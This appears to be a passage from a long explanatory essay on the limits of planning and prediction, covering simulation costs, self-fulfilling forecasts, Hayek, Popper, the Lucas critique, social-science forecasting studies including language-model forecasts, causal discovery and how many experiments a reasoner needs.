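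Something like this is necessary because direct simulation is impractical. A human cell contains about 10^14 atoms, and a simulation of their motion has to advance in steps of about 10^-15 seconds. If each atom takes 1,000 operations per step, simulating one second of one cell takes 10^32 operations. Even with a simple model that leaves out the electrons, a supercomputer that performs 10^18 operations a second would need about three million years.

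The best argument for the layered approach is that nature repeats its parts. Every water molecule obeys the same rules, so a model of a billion water molecules has no more adjustable numbers than a model of a few. A small amount of data can determine those numbers, and the model can then predict situations that nobody has observed. This works well for water, but the parts at higher layers are not identical. Liver cells differ from one another, and voters differ much more than cells do.

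| Layer | Where errors enter | Data that would correct them |
|---|---|---|
| Electrons to molecules | The approximate treatment of electrons | More accurate calculations and measured energies |
| Molecules to cells | Errors from the layer below, missing reactions, and events too rare or slow to simulate | Measured concentrations and reaction rates in living cells |
| Cells to people | Differences between bodies, and the unrecorded state of each brain | Medical records, trials and observed behaviour |
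| People to societies | Unknown beliefs, plans and resources | Surveys, accounts and records of past events |

Errors can pass from one layer to the next. Luise and colleagues note that models that need less computation and are trained on DFT results inherit the faults of DFT. If the bottom layer's estimate of how strongly a drug binds to its target is off by 2 kcal/mol, the layer above will be off by a factor of about 26 in the concentration the drug needs to work. The model of the cell might then show no effect from a drug that would cure the patient. Other errors disappear at higher layers, just as the paths of single air molecules drop out of the calculation of pressure. A reasoner needs to tell which errors will carry upward, and the most dependable way is to compare each layer with measurements.

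Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* shows how much the need for measurements varies. OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a Rubik's Cube in simulation, and the skill carried over to a real cube, with some caveats. The self-driving car company Waymo had a harder task. By 2021 it had driven 20 billion miles in simulation and 20 million on real roads, and it used the data from real roads to check and improve the simulator.

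Another example in the essay is an AI that designs a rocket in simulation. Nobody can simulate a rocket atom by atom, so the programmer has to decide what to leave out, and that requires knowing how rockets fail. For example, fuel sloshing in its tank can push a rocket off course. A very capable reasoner might foresee this from the laws of fluids, so better reasoning would reduce part of the problem. But it could not deduce from the laws of physics that a supplier had delivered a part not rated for the heat, so someone would have to inspect the part.

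For social systems, missing facts are a bigger problem than slow computers. The essay's example is a government that simulates an invasion of Taiwan. The government would need to know where the defenders have put their troops, whether they have secret weapons, and how willing the soldiers on both sides are to fight. An AI could not deduce these facts from first principles, and the government can't hold practice invasions to collect them.

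A reasoner with good measurements can often skip simulating the lower-level physics. Bridge engineers, for example, rely on load tests instead of simulating the electrons in steel.

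## Whether people change their behaviour in response

A prediction is reflexive if it changes what it predicts once people learn of it or act on it. If a town announces that its new bridge will be almost empty at eight in the morning, many drivers may believe the forecast and set out at eight, which would make it wrong. A steel beam, by contrast, bends by the same amount whatever anyone has predicted about it, so bridge engineers can rely on old load tests.

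### Forecasts that change the result

Suppose a pollster publishes a forecast of a party's share of the vote, and some voters like to back a winner. The party's share then depends on the forecast:

actual share = 0.30 + 0.5 × published forecast

| Published forecast | Actual share | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.45 | Too low by 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | Too low by 0.05 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | None |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | Too high by 0.10 |

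Only a forecast of 0.60 comes true. A pollster who knows the formula can publish 0.60 the first time. One who doesn't could approach it by trial and error, publishing 0.30, seeing a result of 0.45, publishing 0.45 before the next election, and so on. Each round would halve the error.

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that at least one public forecast will be correct even after people react to it, if the outcome stays within fixed limits and responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. Herbert Simon showed the same for elections that year. A party's actual vote share can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1, so if it never jumps as the forecast rises from 0 to 1, the two must be equal at some point. In *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986), Grunberg maintained that most self-defeating forecasts have an alternative that would come true.

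A bar that people avoid when they expect a crowd is an exception. Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, imagined 100 people who each enjoy a certain bar only if fewer than 60 of them are there. Suppose they all believe the same public forecast. All 100 turn up if it is below 60, and nobody does if it is 60 or more. No forecast comes true, however intelligent the forecaster, because attendance jumps from 100 to 0 when the forecast reaches 60. If people's tolerance for crowds varied evenly from 0 to 100, a forecast of 50 would be correct, because it would attract the 50 people who can stand a bigger crowd.

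Arthur also simulated the bar without a public forecast. Each person had several rules for guessing the attendance, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and followed whichever had worked best so far. Attendance swung widely from week to week, but its average always settled at 60.

Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may not be able to find it. Palacio-Vera (*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, 2023) points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know exactly how people will respond, including how much they will believe the forecast. If only half as many voters in the example reacted to it, the correct forecast would be 0.40 instead of 0.60. Jordan (*On the predictability of economic events*, 1980) found that a correct forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, when it has to be right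 statistically and draws on more than a very narrow class of data.

Palacio-Vera's own model has two kinds of people. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like savers who rush to a bank because they think everyone else will. Among trackers, more than one forecast can come true. If savers fully believe a forecast that nobody will withdraw money, nobody does, but if they fully believe a forecast of a run, they cause one. The forecast of a run is what the sociologist Robert K. Merton called a self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948, a false belief that leads people to act in a way that makes it true (quoted in Biggs, 2011, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*).

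A forecaster who wants a particular result and doesn't mind publishing a false forecast has more options. To get the party exactly half the vote, the pollster could publish 0.40 while privately expecting 0.50. But this is deception, and it stops working once voters notice that the published forecasts are always wrong.

### Four arguments against planning a society by thought

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no planner could collect the facts needed to run an economy, because millions of people each know a few of them, such as which ship has room for more cargo this week. Prices let people use this knowledge without sharing it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without knowing why. Hayek later added that some of the knowledge doesn't exist until people compete, since nobody knows how cheaply a firm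 could make something until a rival forces it to try.

Better technology partly addresses the first point. In the 1960s the economist Oskar Lange suggested that a computer could solve the equations of a planned economy in less than a second, and firms today track their stock and deliveries in far more detail than any planner could in 1945. But a computer can't collect facts that don't exist yet. A customer may not know what she would pay for a new kind of product until she sees it in a shop, and a reasoner, however capable, would have to estimate it from what she paid for other things.

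Hayek's argument is strongest against a plan that dictates what everyone should do. But a plan can also use knowledge that the planner lacks. To reduce acid rain, the United States passed a law in 1990 that capped total sulphur dioxide emissions from power stations and let their owners trade emission permits. The government didn't need to know which stations could cut emissions most cheaply, because their owners did. By 2007 annual emissions had fallen below the limit set for 2010.

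The philosopher Karl Popper gave a more abstract argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of history. The growth of knowledge strongly affects history, and nobody can predict today what people will discover only tomorrow, because predicting a discovery in full would amount to making it. Popper held that this applied to calculating machines as well as to people, because no predictor can work out its own future results in advance.

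Popper's argument has two gaps. A reasoner that already knows something may be able to predict that other people will discover it. It can also expect a discovery without knowing the details, as when an engineer is confident that batteries will be cheaper in five years but doesn't know how anyone will make them. Popper accepted that economists can predict what will happen under stated conditions. His argument hardly affects a plan for next month, but it is a serious objection to a detailed plan for the next century, because the results would depend on inventions that nobody has thought of.

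The Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas, who published it in 1976, concerns how people respond to the plan itself. Economists had noticed that when inflation was high, unemployment tended to be low, and some concluded that a government could accept more inflation in return for more jobs. Suppose the true relation is:

unemployment = 5% − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose inflation has varied around 2 per cent for years, and people expect it to stay there. The records show that each extra point of inflation goes with half a point less unemployment. Relying on this pattern, the government raises inflation to 6 per cent to bring unemployment down from 5 per cent to 3. This works until people come to expect 6 per cent inflation and set wages and prices accordingly. Unemployment then returns to 5 per cent, but inflation stays at 6. Something like this happened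 in the United States, where inflation and unemployment were both much higher in 1975 than in the mid-1960s, though a jump in oil prices was partly to blame.

More records of the same kind would not have revealed the problem, because expectations had barely changed while the government was collecting them. Edmund Phelps in 1967 and Milton Friedman in 1968 found it by thinking about why people act as they do. They argued that the trade-off would disappear once people expected higher inflation, and later events confirmed this. The Lucas critique is therefore a good reason to distrust plans based on past correlations, but Phelps and Friedman's success is some of the best evidence that a capable reasoner can foresee how people will respond to an untried policy.

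In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning, called many social problems "wicked", partly because every attempt to solve one leaves lasting effects. A city can't build a motorway to see how it works and then put everything back, because people will have moved house and businesses will have closed, so a second attempt would start from different conditions.

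If Rittel and Webber are right that every attempt is a first try, planners can't rely on trial and error, which critics of first-try success often recommend. Careful thought beforehand then becomes more valuable. But Rittel and Webber somewhat overstated the problem, since governments can test many policies on a small scale. In 1997 Mexico began paying poor families to keep their children in school and take them to clinics. It started in 320 randomly chosen villages and compared them with 186 others before extending the programme to those too.

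Rittel and Webber also observed that people disagree about what the problem is. Some residents want the motorway to shorten journeys, and others want to keep their neighbourhood intact. A better reasoner might find a route that satisfies more of them, but if no route satisfies everyone, there is no correct answer.

### Hit songs and individual lives

The sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested how far social influence makes success unpredictable in an experiment known as Music Lab (2006). Their website let 14,341 visitors listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. They assigned each visitor at random to one of nine groups. Visitors in one group saw only the names of the songs and bands. Those in the other eight also saw how often earlier visitors in their own group had downloaded each song.

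These eight groups all started with the same songs, no downloads and the same mix of people, but different songs became hits in different groups. One song, "Lockdown" by the band 52metro, ranked 26th among visitors who couldn't see other people's choices. It came first in one of the eight groups and 40th in another. When the researchers made popularity more visible by listing the songs in order of downloads, success became more unequal and harder to predict. The best songs seldom did badly and the worst seldom did well, but the rest could end up almost anywhere in the rankings.

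Someone who knew everything about the songs and the average listener could therefore have ruled out the worst songs but could not have reliably picked the winner. Early downloads decided much of the outcome and depended on who happened to arrive first. Small early differences grew, much as they do in a chaotic system.

A planner who could control what people saw would have found the market easier to steer than to predict, but could not have made people like just any song. In a later experiment with 12,207 people, Salganik and Watts (2008) swapped the download counts partway through, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became real, but the very best songs gradually recovered. People also downloaded fewer songs overall.

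Individual lives are hard to predict even when nobody sees the forecast. For the Fragile Families Challenge (2020), Salganik and colleagues used a study that had followed 4,242 American families since the birth of a child around 2000. They gave 160 teams almost 13,000 pieces of information per family, gathered up to the child's ninth birthday. For some families, they also gave the teams six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams had to predict these outcomes for the other families.

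The best entries scored about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four measures, where 1 is a perfect score and 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone. They did only slightly better than a simple formula that used four pieces of information. The error depended mostly on which family the teams were predicting and very little on their method. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the records lacked the relevant facts and that a more capable reasoner would not have found much more in them.

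Other kinds of data can help. Wolfram (2025), in *Large language models predict cognition and education*, used short essays that children in another long-running study had written at age 11 about their hopes. Standard survey information predicted the children's later education about as poorly as in the Fragile Families Challenge. Combining the essays with genetic data and teachers' assessments accounted for 38 per cent of the differences in how far they went in education, which is a large improvement but leaves most of the differences unexplained.

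### Forecasting the results of social experiments

Predicting the average effect of a policy on many people is a different task from predicting one person's life, and a planner more often needs the average. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) studied 100 projects whose researchers had invited forecasts of their results between 2020 and 2024. The site hosting them collected 53,298 forecasts, and DellaVigna and Vivalt had results for 66 of the projects. Forecasters tended to overestimate the effects, but the average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be larger. Academics did slightly better than others, although expertise in the particular field didn't help. More confident forecasters were less accurate.

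Social scientists have done worse at predicting changes in society as a whole. *Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023) describes a tournament in which 86 teams made 359 forecasts of how measures such as political polarisation and life satisfaction in the United States would change each month for a year. On average, the teams were no more accurate than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that nothing would change, or than the combined guesses of 802 members of the public. According to UCLA Anderson Review, teams did better if they had published on the topic or had members from several disciplines, so expertise may matter more for this kind of question than for experiments.

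AI systems can now forecast some experiments well. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested six language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text, on experiments whose results came out after the models' training data ended:

1. She collected the plans that researchers had registered before running their experiments.
2. Two AI systems used the plans, without seeing the results, to write and check questions such as how much a discount would change the share of visitors who buy something.
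3. She matched the questions with the published results and removed poor matches, which left 1,459 questions from 36 papers.
4. The models read the plans and answered the questions without access to the internet.

The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's results vary), or about half a point on an exam where marks have a standard deviation of 10 points. Always guessing the average effect in the other papers gave a median error of 0.082. For five of the six models, the ranges given as 80 per cent likely to contain the result did so between 75 and 83 per cent of the time, so their stated uncertainty was about right.

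Some of the remaining error was unavoidable because an experiment with a limited number of people gives a slightly different result each time. Where Vivalt could measure this effect, it made up about two-fifths of Astra's average squared error. Apart from GPT-5.1, the oldest, the models had similar errors on the same questions. Greater ability may therefore bring smaller gains from here on unless the models get more information. The models did tend to forecast better when the researchers' plans were longer.

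Vivalt could use only experiments with detailed plans and results that matched them, and these may be the easiest to forecast. She also can't completely rule out that some results were in the models' training data, but removing the papers that the models forecast most accurately didn't change the conclusion. The researchers had already chosen treatments they considered worth testing, so the models did not have to invent one that would work.

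A model that imitates people convincingly may still be wrong about how they will respond to a policy. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three small, older language models play the parts of 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on climate messages. The models predicted individual answers almost as well as simple statistical formulas fitted to human data. But the models' estimates of how much the messages changed people's answers were wrong by about 9 percentage points on average, twice the error of the formulas.

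The models were least accurate about what people did, as opposed to what they believed. Among the real participants, belief in climate change correlated only weakly with taking action (0.11, where 1 is a perfect correlation). In the models' answers the correlation was 0.39, and it rose to 0.75 when Li and Ji told one model to reason from a theory about values and beliefs. A planner who relied on these models might expect a persuasive message to change behaviour when it changed only opinions.

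Training a model on data from past experiments can reduce errors of this sort. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, further trained a language model on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. Its predictions then matched the spread of human answers 26 per cent better in experiments left out of the training data.

A policy may also work differently when a government extends it to everyone. Bruno Crépon and colleagues (2013) studied a French programme that helped young people look for work. Those who got help found jobs faster, but partly at the expense of other jobseekers in the same area. A model that correctly forecast the benefit to participants could still be badly wrong about the programme's effect on the whole country.

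### Social goals within reach of a first try

Defenders of first-try success reply that a planner seldom needs to predict what each person will do. Opinion polls in American presidential elections, for example, swing widely. Gelman and King recall in *Party Competition and Media Messages in U.S. Presidential Elections* that Michael Dukakis led by 17 percentage points at one stage in 1988 and lost by 8. Yet political scientists could predict the result fairly well from information available before the campaign ended.

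Planners can also predict how people as a group will respond to a strong incentive. Before Stockholm began charging drivers to enter the city centre in 2006, its planners used a traffic model to forecast the effects. Traffic into and out of the centre fell by about a fifth. Jonas Eliasson and colleagues (2013) found that the model had predicted the changes in traffic well enough to design the scheme correctly, though it did not predict how much the queues would shrink. The planners didn't need to know which drivers would take the bus, but they did have years of travel data, and London and Singapore had charged drivers before.

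Incentives fail when people find a way to collect the reward without doing what the planner wanted. In 1902 the French rulers of Hanoi paid people for each rat's tail they handed in. Some people cut off the tails and released the rats to breed, and others raised rats for the money. A more careful reasoner might have foreseen this by asking how someone could earn the reward most easily.

Some rules work however people respond, within broad limits. A cap on pollution limits total emissions regardless of which firms cut theirs, provided that the government can measure emissions and punish cheating. Unemployment insurance pays out more when more people lose their jobs, so nobody has to predict a recession.

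Plans that need everyone to do the same thing can be easier still, because announcing the plan helps to make it work. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on 3 September 1967, and it could not test the change on a few drivers first. But once people expected everyone else to drive on the right, they had an excellent reason to do so too, which made all the drivers trackers in Palacio-Vera's terms. The country reported no more accidents than usual on the following Monday.

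Even a change as large as Poland's move from socialism to a market economy was partly predictable. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) describes a professor who forecast the transition's course fairly accurately by considering only inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate. He expected unemployment to rise faster than it did, because he thought the government would be more ruthless about closing unproductive factories.

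That error came from the decisions of a few people. Averages don't help when one person's decision can change the outcome for everyone. The same essay quotes a thought experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who ask what the twentieth century would have been like if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born female. But some forecasters can predict further ahead than others. In a large forecasting contest, the best group predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days ahead.

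A first try has a good chance of reducing traffic, cutting a measurable kind of pollution or moving a country to a new standard, if the government can enforce the rules and has data on how people responded to something similar. It is much less likely to make a chosen song a hit or to keep a particular family out of poverty with a single measure fixed years ahead. A lasting peace between two hostile governments is even harder to achieve, because each side will study the plan and may gain by doing something the planner didn't expect.

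## Which experiments are needed, and how few will do

A plan needs experiments when existing records don't settle a question it depends on. Experiments can supply missing facts, separate causes from correlations and expose mistaken assumptions. The town that wants a bridge will drill into the riverbed because no existing record shows what lies beneath it. Painted bridges in the region may rust less than bare ones, but towns that can afford paint may also keep their bridges' drains clear, which reduces rust too. To find out whether the paint helps, the engineers paint some test plates, leave others bare and compare them. Before the bridge opens, they park loaded lorries on it to test the assumptions in their calculations. Better reasoning reduces the number of experiments a plan needs, but some plans will still need them.

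### Guesses and tests

Karl Popper, who argued that nobody can predict the course of history, also gave the best-known account of why science needs tests. In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) recalls describing a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919. Adler immediately explained it by his theory of inferiority feelings, although he had never seen the child. Popper came to think that the theory could explain any behaviour. It could say that a man who drowns a child and a man who risks his life to save one both needed to prove that they dared to do it. Such a theory is useless to a planner because it rules nothing out.

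Einstein's theory of gravity, by contrast, predicted that stars seen close to the Sun's edge would appear about 1.75 arcseconds out of place, at least twice the shift Newton's mechanics allowed. The prediction could have failed, because astronomers photographing the 1919 eclipse might have found no shift. Popper concluded that scientists should make bold guesses, work out what each guess rules out, and look for it. *Critical rationalism* describes his later version as a cycle in which scientists start with a problem, propose a tentative theory, eliminate errors and arrive at a new problem.

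Popper and Bayesians both favour tests that a false theory would probably fail. Bayes' rule implies that passing such a test makes a theory more probable, though Popper denied this.

Popper's account allows a person to get something right the first time, although some people read it as ruling this out. A first guess can be true and survive every test. Popper denied only that the guesser could be certain it was true, either before the tests or afterwards.

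Building on Popper's account, the physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that every source of knowledge is fallible, so people make progress by finding and correcting errors. In his view, new problems will always arise, but people can solve them with the right knowledge. Experiments are only one way to find errors. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), he considers the theory that eating a kilogram of grass cures the common cold. Anyone could test it, but nobody bothers, because it doesn't explain how grass could work. A more capable reasoner could reject far more bad ideas in this way and test fewer of them. Deutsch's view therefore supports the belief that thought can replace many trials, but not that it can remove every error.

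### What a failed test leaves open

A failed test doesn't always show what to fix. The physicist Pierre Duhem explained why in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, using an example from optics. Newton had supposed that light consists of tiny, fast projectiles. Together with his other assumptions, this implied that light travels faster in water than in air. In 1850 Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly in water, and many physicists decided that light could not consist of particles. Duhem replied that the experiment had shown only that at least one of Newton's assumptions was false. Newton might instead have been wrong about how water acts on the particles. In 1905 Einstein brought back particles of light, in a different form.

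Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who can't take a patient apart the way a watchmaker takes apart a broken watch, and so has to work out which organ is at fault from symptoms that affect the whole body. Le Verrier had the same difficulty when Uranus and then Mercury strayed from their predicted paths.

The philosopher Larry Laudan argues in *Demystifying Underdetermination* that people often draw too strong a conclusion from this. It may be logically possible to save any theory by blaming something else, but that doesn't make doing so reasonable. Bayes' rule shows the difference. Suppose an engineer tests a bridge deck and it bends more than she predicted. Before the test, she thought her new method of calculation had a 60 per cent chance of being right and her gauge a 95 per cent chance of working, and she expected the reading to match her prediction only if both were sound. The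 chance of a mismatch was 1 − 0.6 × 0.95, or 43 per cent. Now that she has seen one, the probability that the method is wrong is 0.40/0.43, or 93 per cent, and the probability that the gauge is faulty is 0.05/0.43, or 12 per cent. (These add up to more than 100 because both may be wrong.) A second gauge would cheaply settle most of the remaining doubt.

Engineers can also make their work more like the watchmaker's by testing each part before they assemble the whole. If they test only the finished machine, a failure may have dozens of possible causes, and even a more capable reasoner couldn't narrow them down without other evidence about the parts.

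### When watching cannot reveal the cause

Suppose a survey of 100 people finds that 40 are anxious and sleep badly, 10 are only anxious, 10 only sleep badly, and 40 have neither problem. Poor sleep might make people anxious, so that 80 per cent of bad sleepers become anxious but only 20 per cent of good sleepers do. Or anxiety might keep people awake, so that 80 per cent of anxious people sleep badly but only 20 per cent of others do. Both explanations predict exactly these results, and a stressful job that causes both problems could produce them too. Surveying a million more people would not change the odds between the explanations.

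The explanations make different predictions about what happens when someone intervenes:

| Explanation | Anxious people per 100 if everyone is made to sleep well | Bad sleepers per 100 if everyone is made calm |
|---|---|---|
| Poor sleep causes anxiety | 20 | 50 |
| Anxiety causes poor sleep | 50 | 20 |
| A stressful job causes both | 50 | 50 |

Researchers can't make everyone sleep well, but they can toss a coin to decide who gets a treatment that improves sleep. The statistician Ronald Fisher promoted this method, called randomisation, in the 1920s and 1930s. The result of the toss doesn't depend on a person's job or mood, so if the treated group is later calmer than the other by more than chance would explain, the treatment caused the difference.

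Observation alone is sometimes enough to show what causes what. Suppose rain and a sprinkler both wet a lawn, and the sprinkler runs on a timer, whatever the weather. Over the whole year, rain and the sprinkler are unrelated, but on days when the lawn is wet they are related, because if it didn't rain, the sprinkler must have run. This pattern fits rain and the sprinkler causing the wet lawn, but not the wet lawn causing them. A reasoner with good records could settle many causal questions from patterns of this kind, or from the order in which things happened. Such patterns are missing when every variable is directly linked to every other.

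### Four experiments for ten variables

Three variables can be connected in 25 different ways if no variable can affect itself through a loop. For ten variables, the number is about 4 billion billion. One might expect to need an enormous number of experiments to find the right one. But Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2005), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case*, proved that the number needed in the worst case is only:

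experiments = ⌊log₂ N⌋ + 1

The brackets mean "round down". For N = 10, log₂ N is about 3.3, so four experiments are enough. If each experiment can randomise only one variable, the worst case takes N − 1 experiments, or nine.

Few experiments are needed because each one can test many pairs of variables at once. For any two variables X and Y, an experiment that randomises X but not Y shows whether X directly affects Y. If X doesn't, either Y affects X or the two have no direct link. To find out which, the experimenter can randomise Y but not X, or leave both alone and see whether they are still related after allowing for the other variables. Randomising both gives no information about the pair, because chance then determines both values.

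One way to cover all 45 pairs in four experiments is to number the variables from 0 to 9 and write each number with four binary digits, so that 3 becomes 0011 and 7 becomes 0111. Each experiment then randomises the variables that have a 1 in a particular position:

| Experiment | Variables randomised |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 9 |
| 2 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| 4 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 |

Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so at least one experiment randomises one of the pair and not the other. For example, experiment 2 randomises 7 but not 3, and experiment 1 randomises neither. Together, these two experiments determine how 3 and 7 are linked. The same four experiments could handle up to 15 variables. A sixteenth would have the number 1111, so every experiment would randomise it and none would show what affects it.

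The advantage grows with the size of the problem. A thousand variables take ten experiments instead of 999. However, people can seldom randomise hundreds of things at once. If they can randomise at most *k* variables in each experiment, and *k* is less than half of N, the number becomes:

(N/k − 1) + (N/2k) × log₂ k

With 1,024 variables and a limit of 16 at a time, that makes 191 experiments, compared with 11 if there were no limit.

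The proof also assumes that researchers have measured every common cause, that the variables don't form feedback loops, and that the people or things under study are not a skewed sample. Sleep and anxiety may well form a feedback loop, since each can make the other worse. Eberhardt and colleagues also assume enough data to tell exactly which variables are related, so each of the four "experiments" might involve thousands of patients.

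Hidden common causes can increase the number of experiments needed. Eberhardt and colleagues guessed that about 2 log₂ N experiments would be enough for N variables, even when such causes might exist. According to *Efficient Intervention Design for Causal Discovery with Latents* (2020), that many are enough to find out which variables influence which others, directly or through intermediates. But finding the direct links can take a number of experiments proportional to N, even if there turn out to be no hidden causes, because the experimenter has to allow for them.

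Earlier knowledge reduces the number of experiments needed. Suppose past observations have shown that ten variables form a chain, each linked only to its neighbours, and that no hidden causes exist. A single experiment that randomises every second variable then reveals the direction of every link. A reasoner who learns more from existing records can therefore solve the rest of the problem with fewer experiments.

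### Choosing the next experiment

A reasoner can estimate how much an experiment will teach it before running it. The statistician Dennis Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, showed how to do this using Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty. If the hypotheses have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the uncertainty in bits is:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

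The uncertainty over *n* equally likely hypotheses is log₂ *n* bits. The expected information gain of an experiment is the uncertainty before it minus the average uncertainty after it, with each possible result weighted by its probability.

In a puzzle about twelve balls, one ball is slightly heavier or lighter than the rest, and the player has to find it and say whether it is heavy or light, using only a two-pan balance. There are 24 hypotheses, because each of the twelve balls could be the heavy one or the light one. A weighing has three possible results, so two weighings have nine combinations of results, which is too few to distinguish 24 hypotheses. Three weighings have 27, which is just enough. The physicist David MacKay (2002), who discusses the puzzle in a textbook draft, explains that the best weighing is the one whose three results are as close to equally likely as possible.

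| Balls in each pan at the first weighing | Hypotheses left if the left pan is heavier / the right pan is heavier / they balance | Expected gain in bits | Can two more weighings always finish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 / 2 / 20 | 0.82 | No |
| 3 | 6 / 6 / 12 | 1.50 | No |
| 4 | 8 / 8 / 8 | 1.58 | Yes |
| 6 | 12 / 12 / 0 | 1.00 | No |

Weighing six coins against six wastes one of the three possible results, because the pans can't balance. Weighing three against three is nearly as informative as weighing four against four, but if the pans balance, twelve hypotheses remain. *Twelve coins* points out that two weighings can't separate that many.

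A player who starts with four against four and sees the pans balance knows that the odd ball is number 9, 10, 11 or 12:

1. She weighs 9, 10 and 11 against three balls that she now knows to be normal.
2. If the side with 9, 10 and 11 is heavier, one of them is heavy, and weighing 9 against 10 shows which. If that side is lighter, the same weighing finds the light one.
3. If the pans balance, ball 12 is the odd one, and weighing it against a normal ball shows whether it is heavy or light.

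Cleverness can reduce the number of weighings to three, but even an ideal reasoner needs three in the worst case, because nothing it knows beforehand gives the answer. The number falls to zero only if earlier evidence leaves one hypothesis, or if the same action is best under all the remaining hypotheses. For example, someone who means to replace all twelve balls anyway has no reason to weigh them.

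Lindley designed his measure for gaining knowledge rather than for making decisions, so the most informative experiment isn't always the most useful one. A complete geological survey of the valley would give the town's engineers far more bits than one hole drilled where a pier will stand, but the hole may be all they need. The calculation also depends on the reasoner's list of hypotheses. If two of the twelve balls are odd, the player may finish her three weighings and confidently name the wrong ball. Only 3 of the 27 combinations of results in MacKay's solution would show her that something was wrong. A planner who cuts the number of tests to the minimum leaves few chances to discover a false assumption.

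The number of experiments needed also depends on what the experimenter can test. MacKay describes a game in which a submarine hides in one of 64 squares. A player can always find it with six well-chosen yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is in the left half. But a player who can only fire at single squares learns 0.023 bits from the first miss, and needs 32 misses to learn as much as she would from one good question. Testing complete designs one by one is like firing at single squares. It is usually better to test a material or principle that half the designs share, because one result can then eliminate many of them.

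### Learning without practice

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk, goes further in *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* (2023), arguing that practice helps only because it reveals the structure of the environment, which other sources of information may reveal too. A rule of thumb is a claim that a certain action is likely to work in a given environment, for a given goal. Anyone who knows the goal and how the environment works can derive the rule without seeing any examples. Mathematicians learning a new theorem in their own field, for example, can see how it fits with what they already know, so they don't need to write down random strings of symbols to discover how to use it.

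Ruthenis suggests two reasons why people overrate practice. It is often the easiest way to learn how something works, and human brains are much better at quick habits than at slow, abstract reasoning. Someone in a fight, for example, has no time to work out which muscles to move. He also points out that trial and error can't teach anyone to survive situations where the first failure is fatal, yet people have had some success in them.

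The argument is sound if the reasoner already knows the environment's structure. One commenter objected that people need experience to learn that structure, and that nobody who defends practice thinks theory is useless. Even mathematicians try examples to judge which results are likely to hold. The commenter also complained that the essay doesn't name one major engineering breakthrough achieved without practical trials.

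Ruthenis replied that engineers could get a rocket right on the first try without building full-size prototypes, by learning the relevant laws from small experiments, including ones that don't involve rockets. He wrote that people seldom work this way because it costs too much. He answered the objection that measurements have limited precision by saying that if a technology needs more precision than anyone can achieve, trial and error won't produce it either.

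That second answer is too hasty, because a real attempt combines the effects of many unmeasured details in one result. An archer can't measure the wind exactly, but she can see where her first arrow lands and adjust her aim without knowing what each detail was. Small experiments might give her the same information, but only if she knew which details to measure.

Other commenters argued that a reasoner could need far fewer experiments than people do, but would still need some. One gave the example of machines built from a few thousand atoms, which nobody can simulate accurately enough. A reasoner could make and measure a small library of structures, then use the results to predict the properties of many more, so it wouldn't have to build trillions of candidates. Another pointed out that computer screening has lowered the failure rate of candidate medicines, but most still fail, many of them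 in tests on rats and mice.

Ruthenis replied mainly by pointing to AlphaFold. He thinks the available data may narrow down the design of atomic-scale machines almost as tightly as they did the shapes of proteins, but acknowledges that this is an informal judgement. AlphaFold is weak evidence for it, because nobody has an archive of working atomic-scale machines comparable to the Protein Data Bank.

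Ruthenis and his critics disagree less than it seems. He allows experiments on other things before the first full attempt, and they mostly deny that a reasoner could succeed with no new experiments at all. Both could be right about the rocket. They disagree most about cases where nobody knows whether small tests would reveal everything that matters in the finished machine. Anyone who claims that small tests are enough should be able to name the tests and explain why their results would apply to the finished machine.

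### How long experiments take

Even a few experiments can take years. The total time depends mainly on how many must follow one another:

total time = number of rounds × (time to run a round + time to think between rounds)

Suppose a project needs six rounds of tests, each lasting six months, with another six months after each round to analyse the results and design the next. The project would take six years. A reasoner that thought instantly would cut this to three. If it also chose its tests well enough to need only three rounds, the project would take 18 months. If it could choose every test in advance and run them all at once, the project would take six months, which more thinking couldn't shorten unless someone found a quicker test.

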